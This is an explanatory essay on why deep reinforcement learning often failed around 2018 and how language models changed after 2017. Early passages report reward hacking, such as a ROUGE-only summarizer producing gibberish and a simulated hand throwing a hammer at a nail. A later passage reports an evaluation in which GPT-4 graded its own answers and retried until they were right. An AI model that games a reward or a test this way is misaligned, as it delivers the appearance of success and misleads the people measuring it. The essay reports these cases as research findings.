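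*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) shows the same problem in language. Researchers at Salesforce trained a summarizer to raise its ROUGE score, which measures how much a summary overlaps with one that a person wrote. Training on the score alone produced the highest results on two versions of ROUGE, but one summary of a motor-racing story ended with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And." For 100 news articles, five people rated each summary without knowing which model had written it. They rated the summaries from the model trained only on ROUGE the least readable.

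But reinforcement learning helped when it was combined with imitation. A model trained both to imitate human summaries and to raise ROUGE got the best ratings for readability and relevance, ahead of the model trained by imitation alone. Training to raise ROUGE harmed the summaries when it was the only goal.

Irpan had heard other stories from colleagues. In one, a simulated hand that was supposed to hammer in a nail punched it instead. When the researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail. Irpan had not seen these cases himself, but he found them easy to believe.

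He considered such loopholes less common than a failure in which the agent settles for a mediocre habit. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner that moves only forward or backward and earns reward for speed. In one run it learned to travel on its back. Irpan guessed that it had first found that falling forward earned more than standing still, and then that pushing hard enough to somersault earned slightly more. Once it was landing on its back every time, wriggling along from there was easier to learn than getting up and running. The reward was correct and running would have earned more, but every small change from the habit earned less.

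### Ten runs on a pendulum

Irpan's evidence on reliability comes from one of the easiest tasks available, in which a program applies a turning force to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. The program receives three numbers as input and outputs one, and its reward rises steadily as the pendulum approaches the vertical. Irpan trained the same program ten times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the network's starting weights and the program's random actions. Seven runs worked and three failed, and he wrote that "A 30% failure rate counts as working" in this field.

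Ten runs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, since three failures would be unsurprising at any true rate from about 7% to 65%. Andrej Karpathy had independently given the same 30% figure as a rule of thumb, and in a published test on HalfCheetah that Irpan cited, roughly a quarter of the runs earned almost no reward.

Failures like these make bugs hard to find. If correct code fails 30% of the time, it will fail three times in a row by chance about 3% of the time, so a researcher needs many runs to tell a bug from a bad seed. Irpan expected to reproduce one published algorithm in two or three weeks, but it took him six, even though he could ask its first author, an intern in the same group, for help.

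He traced the instability to the fact that the learner collects its own data, whereas in ordinary supervised learning the examples don't depend on how well the network is doing. A policy that happens to find something good early gets better examples to learn from and improves quickly, while an unlucky one collects poor examples and becomes less likely to try anything else.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, tested this sensitivity more systematically. They ran four popular algorithms on simulated bodies, generally with five seeds for each setting, and changed one thing at a time. Some of the changes should hardly have mattered:

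| What they changed | Average score on HalfCheetah |
|---|---|
| Program code for the algorithm TRPO, same settings | 1,939, 834 or 205, depending on whose version they ran |
| Size of the policy network for the algorithm PPO | 2,201 with two layers of 64 units, −1,180 with layers of 400 and 300 |
| Algorithm, with default settings | from 1,255 for TRPO to 5,037 for DDPG |

The ranking of the algorithms also depended on the task. On Hopper, a one-legged body that falls over easily, TRPO scored 2,965 on average and DDPG scored 1,632. DDPG could also fail to learn on HalfCheetah when every reward was multiplied by a constant below 0.01, even though this scaling doesn't change the best policy.

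In their most quoted experiment, Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a standard test gave a probability of 0.0016 that so large a gap would arise by chance. But there are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some of them will nearly always appear to show a real difference. The experiment therefore shows how easily five runs can mislead, but not how often they do. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

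Some results were more stable. TRPO's scores on Hopper varied little from seed to seed, and Henderson and colleagues found that more runs were unnecessary there. Irpan also pointed out that someone with a product to ship may not care about the instability. A company could train a trading program with three seeds, try all three and keep the one that earned the most. This works where training runs are cheap and testing a bad program does no damage.

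### Random search with no neural network

Another group asked whether the standard tests needed deep learning at all. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, replaced the neural network with a single table of numbers, M. Multiplying the body's current state by M gives the motor commands. To improve M, their program picks a random change δ and tries out both M + νδ and M − νδ, where ν is a small number. It does this for several random changes and then updates the table:

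M ← M + (α / bσ) · Σ [ r(M + νδ) − r(M − νδ) ] · δ

Here r is the total reward from one attempt, so each change is weighted by how much better it did than its opposite. The program keeps only the b most promising changes. It divides by σ, the spread of the rewards, so the steps stay a reasonable size as scores grow, and α sets the overall step size. It also rescales the state so a measurement that runs from 90 to 100 does not outweigh one that runs from −1 to 1.

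The method, whose basic idea is at least 50 years old, was competitive with the best deep methods on six simulated bodies. On Hopper it reached the target score in 1,973 attempts on average, compared with 10,000 for TRPO. It needed more attempts than TRPO on Walker2d, a two-legged body, and scored less than half as high as SAC, a deep method, on HalfCheetah. But its average reward of over 11,500 on Humanoid was the highest anyone had reported. A typical Humanoid run took 21 minutes on one 48-processor machine to reach a good score, whereas TRPO took about a day.

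Mania and colleagues' method took so little compute that they could run it with 100 seeds on every task. It succeeded about 70% of the time on five of the bodies and 20% on Walker2d. In some Humanoid runs, the figure hopped on one leg or walked backward. The method was still unstable despite its simplicity, so neural networks cannot have been the only cause of the instability. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Recht expected high variability from every method that learns without a model of the system it controls.

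The experiments also exposed weaknesses in the tests. The Humanoid task gave 5 points for every step in which the simulated figure did not fall, so standing still for the full 1,000 steps earned nearly 5,000. Other researchers had counted 2,500 or 5,280 points as success. Recht suspected that high scores came more from exploiting approximations in the simulator than from learning a reasonable way to walk. Papers that reported how few attempts a method needed usually left out the attempts used to find good settings.

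This supports Irpan's points about instability and the strength of simpler methods. It is not evidence against learning from reward in general, since random search also works by trial and error against a score. Mania and colleagues also did not try the obstacle courses of Heess and colleagues, where a body has to react to the ground ahead. On a small textbook control problem, random search needed orders of magnitude more experience than a more traditional method, which estimates the system's equations from data and then solves for the best controller.

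### Laser tag with strangers

Programs that learn together can come to depend on each other's behavior. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents to play laser tag in a small maze. Each agent saw only the area around it and earned a point for hitting the other with a beam twice. The researchers repeated the training several times with different random seeds, then paired player 1 from one run with player 2 from another. All the agents had learned the same game by the same method, but the new partners had never trained together.

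On the smallest map, partners who had trained together scored 30.44 points between them on average, and strangers scored 20.03. The proportional loss is

(30.44 − 20.03) / 30.44 = 34.2%

On two larger maps, where the agents saw less of the maze, the loss was 62.5% and 71.7%. In a version where the agents only gathered apples, the loss was 0.3%, presumably because neither agent needed to respond to the other.

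Irpan had run into this problem in his own research. He and his colleagues trained a program to play a simple mathematical game against a perfect opponent. It played well, but got worse when the opponent started making mistakes. This seems to conflict with the success of AlphaZero, which trained only against itself and still beat other opponents. Irpan's intuition was that two copies of the same program improve at the same pace and keep challenging each other, while in other training setups one side can get ahead and learn to exploit the weaknesses of a particular opponent.

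Lanctot and colleagues also found that more varied practice could remove most of the overfitting to a partner caused by the usual training method. They trained each agent against a mixture of policies at different skill levels instead of a single partner. The loss with strangers fell to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0% on the three maps. On the largest map, agents trained this way scored slightly less than before with their own partners (18.72 points, down from 20.15) but much more with strangers (15.90, up from 5.71).

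### Five conditions for success

Irpan then looked at the cases where deep reinforcement learning had worked and listed what they had in common. He did not think any of the five conditions was strictly necessary, but the more of them a problem met, the better its chances. He drew them largely from games such as Go and Dota 2, an online battle game. They can also be applied to robot grasping and open conversation, which he did not score:

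| Condition | Go | One-on-one Dota 2 | Robot grasping | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly unlimited experience | yes | yes, with enough computers | only in an approximate simulator | no, since people must reply |
| A simplified problem | the game is already tidy | yes, heavily | possible, with a few objects on a table | no, or it stops being open |
| Self-play | yes | yes | no opponent | two copies can talk, but neither wins |
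| A clean reward that is hard to cheat | yes, win or lose | yes for the result, less so for points along the way | partly, if sensors can confirm the grip | no |
| Frequent reward | no, only at the end | yes, for kills and damage | only if people shape it | only if people rate each reply |

Deep reinforcement learning succeeded at Go, which met the first four conditions but not the last. Dota 2 looks much harder, but OpenAI's 2017 program played only the opening phase, with one character against an identical one, and bought its equipment from a list that people had written. It also seems to have read the state of the game directly from the software rather than from the screen. Irpan did not fault OpenAI for this, since it is sensible to start with the easier problem.

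By mid-2018 OpenAI had moved on to teams of five in Dota 2. In *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw*, an essay published in The Gradient that year, the Stanford student Andrey Kurenkov granted that this was far more impressive than Go, which he called "the hardest easy problem". But he noted that training took 128,000 processor cores and thousands of years' worth of play, and that the game was still easy to simulate.

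Grasping meets some of the conditions if engineers arrange the task carefully, and conversation meets almost none. People have recorded a huge amount of conversation, but the recordings show how people answered each other, not how they would have answered the program, so they cannot replace practice in Irpan's sense.

The conditions also explain a success outside games. Google used reinforcement learning to design neural networks, with each design's accuracy on test images as the reward. This reward was exactly what the designers wanted, and it reflected even a change from 70% to 71%. The program found an excellent design after training 12,800 networks, far fewer than the millions of attempts common elsewhere.

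### The routes Irpan thought might work

The end of the essay is much more hopeful. "I see no reason why deep RL couldn't work, given more time," Irpan wrote, and he listed several ways it might happen.

Some of the improvements Irpan considered would help an agent learn more from each attempt. An agent that learns a model of its surroundings can practice in that model, although Irpan thought that learning such models from images was usually still too hard. An agent can also treat a failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach wherever it ended up, which gives it something to learn from when the real reward is rare. Faster computers would make wasted attempts matter less, though he doubted that hardware alone would be enough.

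The reward itself could be learned. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues had trained a network to predict which of an agent's behaviors people would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward. In some cases the agent learned better from this reward than from the one programmers had written. Irpan also expected a lot from transferring skills between tasks, including from simulators to real robots, and from training on more varied problems. Variety had helped in the obstacle courses of Heess and colleagues, where bodies trained on hurdles coped better with some changes in friction, slope and their own strength than bodies trained on flat ground.

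Irpan suggested in one short paragraph that reinforcement learning could be used only to fine-tune a policy, after some faster method had given it a reasonable start. This approach later mattered most for language. The original AlphaGo had been trained this way, and Salesforce's better summarizer had mixed imitation with reward.

Starting with imitation helps a lot in the chain of 20 two-way choices, which random play completes about once in a million attempts. An agent that has learned from imitation to get each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its attempts, which is often enough to learn from a reward that comes only at the end. Imitation doesn't fix a badly chosen reward, however, and it requires examples. Enormous numbers of examples already existed for language, but recordings of robots at work were much scarcer. Developers of language models used imitation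 followed by reinforcement learning on a large scale from 2022.

### Tessler's reply in 2020

Two years later, Chen Tessler, a researcher at the Technion in Israel, replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that most of the problems on Irpan's list had been dealt with. He pointed to methods that needed less experience, learned from a fixed set of existing data, based rewards on human preferences or escaped poor strategies more easily. He also cited agents that could cope with unfamiliar situations, such as OpenAI's robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube.

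By Tessler's stated standard, deep reinforcement learning works if it finds good solutions consistently and does not fail completely on some seeds. He focused mainly on continuous control, the family of tasks that includes the simulated runners. His argument was plausible within those limits, because newer algorithms and massive parallel computing had made training more dependable.

Tessler's own examples show how much results still depended on tuning. The TD3 algorithm had failed completely on Humanoid in earlier reports, but Tessler got it to match the best methods by adjusting its settings. He also varied the discount factor γ. An agent effectively plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, or 100 steps at the usual 0.99. This value was best for Hopper, where higher ones made training unstable, but it made the agent plan too few steps ahead for Swimmer, another simulated body. An agent that works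 on every seed once an expert has found the right settings meets Tessler's standard, but not that of Irpan, who had complained that the technology was not "plug-and-play".

*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a much larger study from the same year, reports similar results from more than 250,000 experiments on five simulated control tasks. Performance depended on many low-level choices, including, to the researchers' surprise, how the agent's actions were distributed before training. The study also cites earlier work comparing PPO with TRPO, the algorithm PPO was meant to improve on. That work traced most of PPO's advantage to details of the code.

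Tessler was right that deep reinforcement learning was coming to need less practice. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) describes a retuned version of Rainbow that reached a median of 206% of the human score on 53 Atari games after 10 million steps, when the original would have been at about 70%. Progress on physical robots took longer to show. In *Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lampe, Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained robot arms to stack objects of various shapes using camera images and the robots' own practice, with no simulator and no human demonstrations. They made this practical by retraining repeatedly on all the robots' past attempts, including the failures. The arms clearly beat earlier results on the same test, but this came three years after Tessler had declared most of the problems tackled, and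 it covered only one kind of task.

Tessler did not address Irpan's observation that hardly anyone used deep reinforcement learning outside research. Learning from human preferences did offer a way to avoid writing a reward by hand. Of the advances Tessler listed, it was the most relevant to conversation, which has no score. In 2020, most of the evidence for his optimism still came from simulators, which provide the practice and exact measurements that Irpan had said other problems lacked.

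## Language from 2017 to 2026: what failed, and what training on text changed

Michael Jordan's essay "Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet" appeared in April 2018, two months after Irpan's essay on why one method often failed. Jordan objected to the goal most people had in mind when they talked about AI, which was to build machines that think as well as people do. He called this human-imitative AI, and thought that progress toward it had been limited and that engineers had more urgent work.

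His main example was an ultrasound scan, fourteen years earlier, of the child he and his spouse were expecting. A geneticist saw white spots around the heart and put the risk of Down syndrome at 1 in 20. Jordan traced the statistics to a British study from a decade before, which had used a scanner with a lower resolution, so the spots on the newer machine were probably noise. The geneticist then recalled that Down syndrome diagnoses had gone up when the new machine arrived. A program that imitated the geneticist perfectly would have repeated the mistake. Jordan wanted an engineering discipline for systems that use data from one place and time to guide decisions in another.

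He also complained about how researchers pursued the imitative goal. They gathered data, trained deep networks and demonstrated programs that copied narrow human skills, but few explanatory principles came out of it. This drew attention away from four old problems that nobody had solved:

- bringing meaning and reasoning into programs that process language
- inferring and representing cause and effect
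- representing uncertainty in a form that computers can handle efficiently
- building systems that form and pursue long-term goals

Jordan did not predict that deep learning would fail at any of these.

The Harvard Data Science Review reprinted the essay with 11 comments in its first issue in 2019, according to Conversable Economist's *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?* (2019). Many commentators agreed with Jordan. Barbara Grosz, in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article* (2019), thought he had shown that many people had lost sight of the full richness of human intelligence. Brendan McCord and Andrew Lo did not accept his framing.

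The bluntest disagreement came from Stephen Hanson, a psychologist at Rutgers, who called his rebuttal "AI: Nope, the revolution is here and this time it is the real thing". He and Jordan discussed it in June 2021, and AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) gives the conversation in full. Hanson remembered meeting Google researchers at a conference in about 2017 whose translation program got phenomenal results. When he asked how they dealt with syntax, they said they didn't know much about it and weren't really working with a linguist, which alarmed him. Jordan said he didn't think such work would be very successful in the real world, and Hanson answered that people already used it in many situations. Hanson was right about that, since Google had begun moving its public translation service to neural networks in 2016.

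### Brooks and the book

In July 2018, Rodney Brooks proposed a harder test of language, which was reading a book. *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* listed it among seven things that AI could hardly do at all. Authors leave out whatever they expect every reader to know, so a reader has to fill in many steps from common sense. Brooks borrowed some examples from Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, including whether sticking a pin in a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin, and whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt.

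Brooks knew that programs could handle small pieces of this. Google and Bing both translated "The telephone is working. The electrician is working." into German correctly, although German uses a different verb for each. He granted that deep networks sometimes learned a little common sense. But he didn't think they could combine the pieces the way small children do, and a passage of 20 or 30 words might require several at once.

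Brooks warned against taking exam results as evidence that a program can read. A student who passes a calculus exam usually understands calculus, because the exam samples what calculus students can do, but the same inference doesn't work for a program. James Slagle's program outperformed MIT undergraduates on a freshman calculus exam in 1961, and 57 years later no program was close to earning an MIT degree. Brooks was "supremely confident" that this would take more than another fifty years.

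### Four ways to fool a language program

Published tests gave Jordan and Brooks good reason for doubt. On SQuAD, a popular set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the best program of 2017 was only a few points behind people, scoring 84.7 to their 91.2 on F1, a measure out of 100 that gives partial credit for overlapping words.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested question-answering programs by adding to each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. One question was which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and a leading program correctly answered John Elway. When the researchers added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the program changed its answer to Jeff Dean. Across 16 programs, such sentences cut the average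 score from 75 to 36. Adding ungrammatical strings of words brought the average for four programs down to 7. People's scores also fell with the added sentences, but by only about 13 points. The programs had evidently been looking for words that resembled the question, which is usually enough in paragraphs that aren't designed to mislead them.

A second test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, was meant to require common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Since the sentences are almost identical, word patterns should be little help. A contest in July 2016 offered $25,000 for a score of at least 90%. It began with a round of similar pronoun questions, on which people scored about 90%. The best program scored 58%, compared with about 45% for guessing, and nobody qualified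 for the next round, which would have used actual Winograd schemas.

The third weakness was in a test of logical inference. A program reads two sentences and decides whether the second must be true given the first, must be false, or could be either. To build the test, researchers paid workers to read a first sentence, such as "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", and write a second sentence for each answer. Gururangan and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, suspected that the workers' writing habits gave away the answers. They trained a simple program on counts of the words and word pairs in the second sentence alone. It should have done no better than chance, about 33%, but it got 67% on one large dataset and 53% on another.

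The program had learned the workers' shortcuts. To write a false sentence quickly, workers often added "no" or "nobody", and to write a true one they often replaced a specific word with a vaguer one, such as "dog" with "animal". More capable programs seem to have used the same clues. One that scored 86.5% on the first dataset got only 72.7% on the questions that the half-question program had got wrong. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) describes work in which, on six of ten datasets, programs that saw half the question did better than always giving the most common answer.

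Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni designed the fourth test, SCAN, to find out whether networks could recombine what they had learned. The network translates commands into actions, so "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. A network trained on a random 80% of about 20,000 commands got over 99% of the rest right. In another version, the training commands included "jump" only by itself, but used the other verbs in every kind of longer command. A person who knows "walk twice" and "jump" can carry out "jump twice" right away. The best network got about 1% of the new "jump" commands right. When the test commands required longer sequences of actions than any in training, the best score was about 21%.

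These networks could generalize to new commands only when those commands were mixed in among familiar ones. Brooks had made the same complaint about common sense, saying that networks couldn't combine the pieces.

### Predicting the next word

The method that changed this was already in development. Researchers trained a network to predict each word of ordinary text from the words before it. A network trained this way is a language model, and the first, general stage of its training is called pretraining. For a text of T words, training reduces the loss

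L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the network gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose a text goes "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too" and the next word is "big". If the network had given "big" a probability of 0.2, the loss for that word is 1.61. If it had given 0.5, the loss is 0.69. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the right word and lower the others. Grammar helps with this prediction, and so does knowing what goes into suitcases, so the network can lower its loss by picking up both.

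A Go program that learns only from results gets much less information than a model trained on text. A game of 200 moves gives it one win or loss, which is at most one bit, and it has to work out which moves mattered. A text of 200 words gives a language model about 200 predictions, each with the right answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, one answer could supply up to log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits, although most supply much less because the words are easier to guess. AlphaGo Zero's search partly made up for the shortage, but search needs exact rules, which conversation doesn't have.

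The other half of the change was a new network design, the transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in June 2017. Most earlier language networks read a text one word at a time and had to carry everything they had read forward in a single summary. A transformer lets each word draw directly on other words in the text. It computes three lists of numbers for each word: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that word i gives to word j is

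exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the lists and the sum runs over all the words that i can draw on. The word's new representation is the average of their values, with these weights. If "it" matched "trophy" with a score of 2 and "suitcase" with a score of 1, and nothing else counted, it would take 73% of its new information from "trophy" and 27% from "suitcase". The network does this many times over, in layers. During training it can process all the words of a text at once, so it makes good use of chips that do many calculations in parallel.

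OpenAI's first GPT came out in June 2018, between Jordan's essay and Brooks's. It was a transformer with 117 million weights, pretrained on about 7,000 unpublished books. After a little more training for each task, it beat the best earlier programs on 9 of 12 language tests. In October 2018, Google's BERT used a variant of the method, in which the network fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. It set records on 11 tasks and scored 93.2 on SQuAD, two points above the human score.

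GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion words and pieces of words. It could often do a new task without further training if the user described the task or gave it a few examples. Earlier programs had needed thousands of labeled examples for each task.

Pretraining was deep learning, but it was not the method that had won at Atari and Go. It uses no reward, opponent, exploration or search, and developers added reinforcement learning only later. Its closest counterpart in the game programs was the original AlphaGo's imitation of strong players. Go programs soon did without human examples, but language models learned mainly from them. The success of language models therefore counts heavily against the claim that deep learning as a whole would stall on language, but not against the narrower claim about the game methods.

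### What became of the tests

Later programs did far better on all of the tests that had exposed weaknesses in the programs of 2016 to 2018, but researchers often had to change a test before they could learn anything from the improvement.

| Test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD questions | 84.7 in 2017 (people 91.2) | 93.2 in 2018 (BERT) |
| Pronouns that need common sense | 58% in 2016, on similar questions | 90.1% in 2019, on Winograd schemas |
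| Inference, with questions written to fool programs | about 43% in the two harder rounds, 2019 | 63% and 67% in 2023 (Google's PaLM 2) |
| SCAN, longer sequences | about 21% in 2018 | 99.7% in 2022 |

Programs largely solved the Winograd schemas within three years of the contest. A pretrained network that Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues had trained further on 44,000 similar problems correctly answered 90.1% of a standard set of 273. GPT-3 got nearly 90% with no such training. OpenAI found that 45% of these questions might have overlapped with GPT-3's training text, but removing them lowered the score by less than three points. In 2022 several of the people most associated with the challenge, including Davis and Marcus, published a paper called "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge". They accepted that programs had solved it, but not that the programs therefore had common sense. The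 schemas were easier to solve from patterns in text than their designers had expected.

*Adversarial NLI* (2019) replaced the questions in the inference test. Over three rounds, workers wrote new second sentences to fool the best programs of the time. A strong pretrained network, trained further on only the new questions, got 43.3% and 43.0% in the last two rounds. A version that saw just the second sentence got 42.6% and 41.5%, so reading the first sentence had barely helped. GPT-3 was still close to chance on most of the test. Three years later, PaLM 2 scored 63% and 67% on the last two rounds, which was a clear improvement but well short of solving the test.

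A language model's score on SCAN depended on how it was prompted. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google showed an OpenAI model 14 examples of how to break a long command into shorter ones and translate those first. It then got 99.7% of the longer commands right, but only about 16% when the examples just spelled out the steps of each translation. The model had also learned from English what "twice" means, so its success doesn't contradict Lake and Baroni, who had shown that a network trained on SCAN alone could not recombine its commands. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small made-up languages, so that it practiced recombining words. It solved the "jump" test almost perfectly but still failed on kinds of recombination that it had not practiced.

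Of these failures, distraction by irrelevant text has lasted longest. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school math problems, for example that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. Accuracy dropped by up to 65%, and by 17.5% for o1-preview, OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time. In 2025 another group found that a reasoning model was more than twice as likely to answer wrongly when they added a remark about how much cats sleep. But such models rarely made mistakes on the original problems, so even doubling their error rate lowered accuracy far less than Jia and Liang had seen.

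Brooks's reading test is harder to score because he never reduced it to a set of questions. By 2024 some models could take in several long books at once. Google gave Gemini 1.5 a 500-page grammar of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, along with a word list and about 400 translated sentences. The model learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. This looked like learning a skill from a book, which was what Brooks had asked for. Seth Aycock and colleagues then separated the contents of such a book and found that nearly all the benefit came from its translated example sentences rather than its explanations of the grammar.

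Novels published too recently to be in the training data allow a more direct check. In mid-2024, Marzena Karpinska and colleagues wrote pairs of nearly identical claims about such books, one true and one false. Readers of the books judged both claims in a pair correctly 97% of the time. The best model, GPT-4o, did so 55.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result mostly shows that answering questions about a paragraph and following a whole novel were still different abilities in 2024.

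His warning about exams held up at least once. A 2023 paper reported that GPT-4 could answer every question in a test drawn from MIT's mathematics and computer science courses. Three MIT students found that some of the questions couldn't be answered from the information given. GPT-4 had also graded its own answers, and the procedure let it try again until it got them right.

### Whether text alone can carry meaning

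In 2020 two linguists, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, argued that a program trained only on text could not understand language, however well it did on tests like these. They defined form as whatever can be observed of language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language. They wrote this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what the speaker intends to communicate with it. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. Because a language model's training data contain only the e's, Bender and Koller concluded that the model cannot learn the relation, however capable it is and however much text it is trained on.

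They illustrated this with an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable, and a highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it gets so good at predicting replies that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of the people. If the other person describes a catapult for throwing coconuts, a reply like "great job" can pass. But when the same person writes that a bear is chasing them and asks what to do with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

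Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and got useless answers. Within months, the writer Gwern Branwen tried it on GPT-3 and got several sensible answers. This undermined the story's prediction about what the octopus could say. It did not refute the definitions, since a program could give good advice about bears without having any link from the word to the animal. One reply was that the octopus hadn't read enough, because the cable carried only two people's small talk, whereas the web contains a great deal of advice about bears.

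A more technical reply is that text can contain some evidence of meaning. Bender and Koller had described a program that reads a huge amount of Java code but never sees what any of it does when it runs. They acknowledged that some code comes with tests that state the correct output, and that a learner able to recognize these would have partial access to meaning. William Merrill and colleagues studied the general case in 2021. They proved that a learner can work out how to imitate meaning from assertions in text if every expression means the same thing in every context, but that this can be impossible if meaning depends on context. Meaning in human language constantly depends on context, so the proof gives some support to Bender and Koller, though only for a learner that must imitate meaning exactly.

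Other critics rejected the definition of meaning. Words such as "justice" don't refer to any object. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, and that a network could learn those relations from text.

To test whether a network can model what lies behind its training text, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT on games of the board game Othello, each written as a list of squares. The network never saw a board or the rules. A second program could identify what was on each square from the network's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% when the network had random weights. When the researchers altered this internal representation of the board, the network changed its predictions to moves that were legal in the altered position. So a network trained only on form can build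 a model of what produced the form. Othello is an easy case, however, because the list of moves completely determines the board, whereas no text completely determines a real thing such as a bear.

In a 2022 survey of language researchers by Julian Michael and colleagues, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some nontrivial sense.

The dispute has shifted since then, partly because the leading models no longer learn from text alone. They also train on images, the results of running code and people's ratings of their answers, and Bender and Koller's argument was not about such systems. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how one of their models completed a request for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that it used much of the same internal machinery for all three. This is evidence that the model has concepts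 that don't belong to any one language, though a defender of Bender and Koller can answer that these concepts are still not connected to actual small things.

Some prominent researchers remain skeptical. At a Paris conference in February 2025, described in HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?*, Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen said that language models lack understanding and any notion of truth. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that training on text alone would never produce human intelligence. His reason, unlike Bender and Koller's, was that a four-year-old has taken in more data through sight than the largest language models have from text. Bender has since broadened her attack, and in *The AI Con* (2025) she and Alex Hanna call AI a marketing term.

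*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) avoids the question of whether the models are intelligent agents by comparing them to writing, print and markets, which let people use what others have learned without being agents themselves. The comparison is useful for thinking about the models' effects on society, but it doesn't show what happens inside a model when it answers a new question.

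### Jordan since the language models

Jordan no longer thinks the question of understanding matters much. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026), he recalled visiting Amazon around 2000, when its programs predicted, for example, which ships in the Indian Ocean would run late. His answer to whether the programs understood logistics was "Who cares?", because the predictions were good enough to plan around. In 2018 he had put meaning first on his list of open problems, and in 2021 he still wanted programs that grasped meaning in the world and did not just mimic people.

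Jordan has also conceded that language models have in some ways reached the goal of AI, if that goal is defined narrowly as passing the Turing test. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at once, and 73% of the time they picked GPT-4.5 as the human. Jordan largely credits data and methods that were decades old for the models' success. He still dismisses the larger goal, calling artificial general intelligence "a PR term".

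Jordan (2025), in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, describes a language model as a collective product. Someone who talks to one is talking indirectly to the huge number of people who wrote its training text, and the model turns their agreements into useful abstractions. He thinks comparing a model to a culture is as accurate as comparing it to a person. *How AI Fails Us*, which he wrote with Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues in 2021, made a similar argument, objecting to the treatment of intelligence as autonomous when it is social.

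This leads Jordan to an economic complaint. Search engines copied people's writing too, but they sent readers back to the writers, whereas a chatbot answers the question itself and the writer gets nothing. Jordan thinks designers should build payment and incentives into these systems from the start. He cites a music company whose board he sits on, which pays musicians directly when a brand uses their songs.

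Incentives also affect whether data can be trusted. Suppose a regulator approves 5% of useless drugs by mistake, an approved drug earns $1 billion, and a trial costs $10 million. A company that submits a useless drug can expect to earn $50 million (5% of $1 billion), so submitting it is profitable. More data about each drug won't remove the temptation unless the error rate gets very low. Jordan and his colleagues design contracts that let companies choose how much of the cost and risk to carry, but don't let them expect a profit from a product that doesn't work.

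His most specific technical criticism concerns uncertainty, the third problem on his 2018 list. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is very accurate overall. But Jordan and his colleagues used its predictions to study proteins with quantum fluctuations, few of which laboratories had measured, and got confidence intervals that were much too narrow and missed the true value. Scientists tend to ask about exactly such cases, because they are at the edge of what anyone knows. The group's remedy, prediction-powered inference, combines many predictions with a few real measurements:

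corrected average = average prediction − average error on the measured cases

If a model predicts that 40% of 200 million proteins have some property, and its predictions run 6 percentage points too high on 500 proteins that a laboratory has checked, the corrected estimate is 34%. Under standard statistical assumptions, the confidence interval around that estimate contains the true percentage at the stated rate. The method corrects an average, but it can't be used to determine whether a particular chatbot answer is right. At the Paris conference, Jordan said that current models have a poor notion of what it means to know something.

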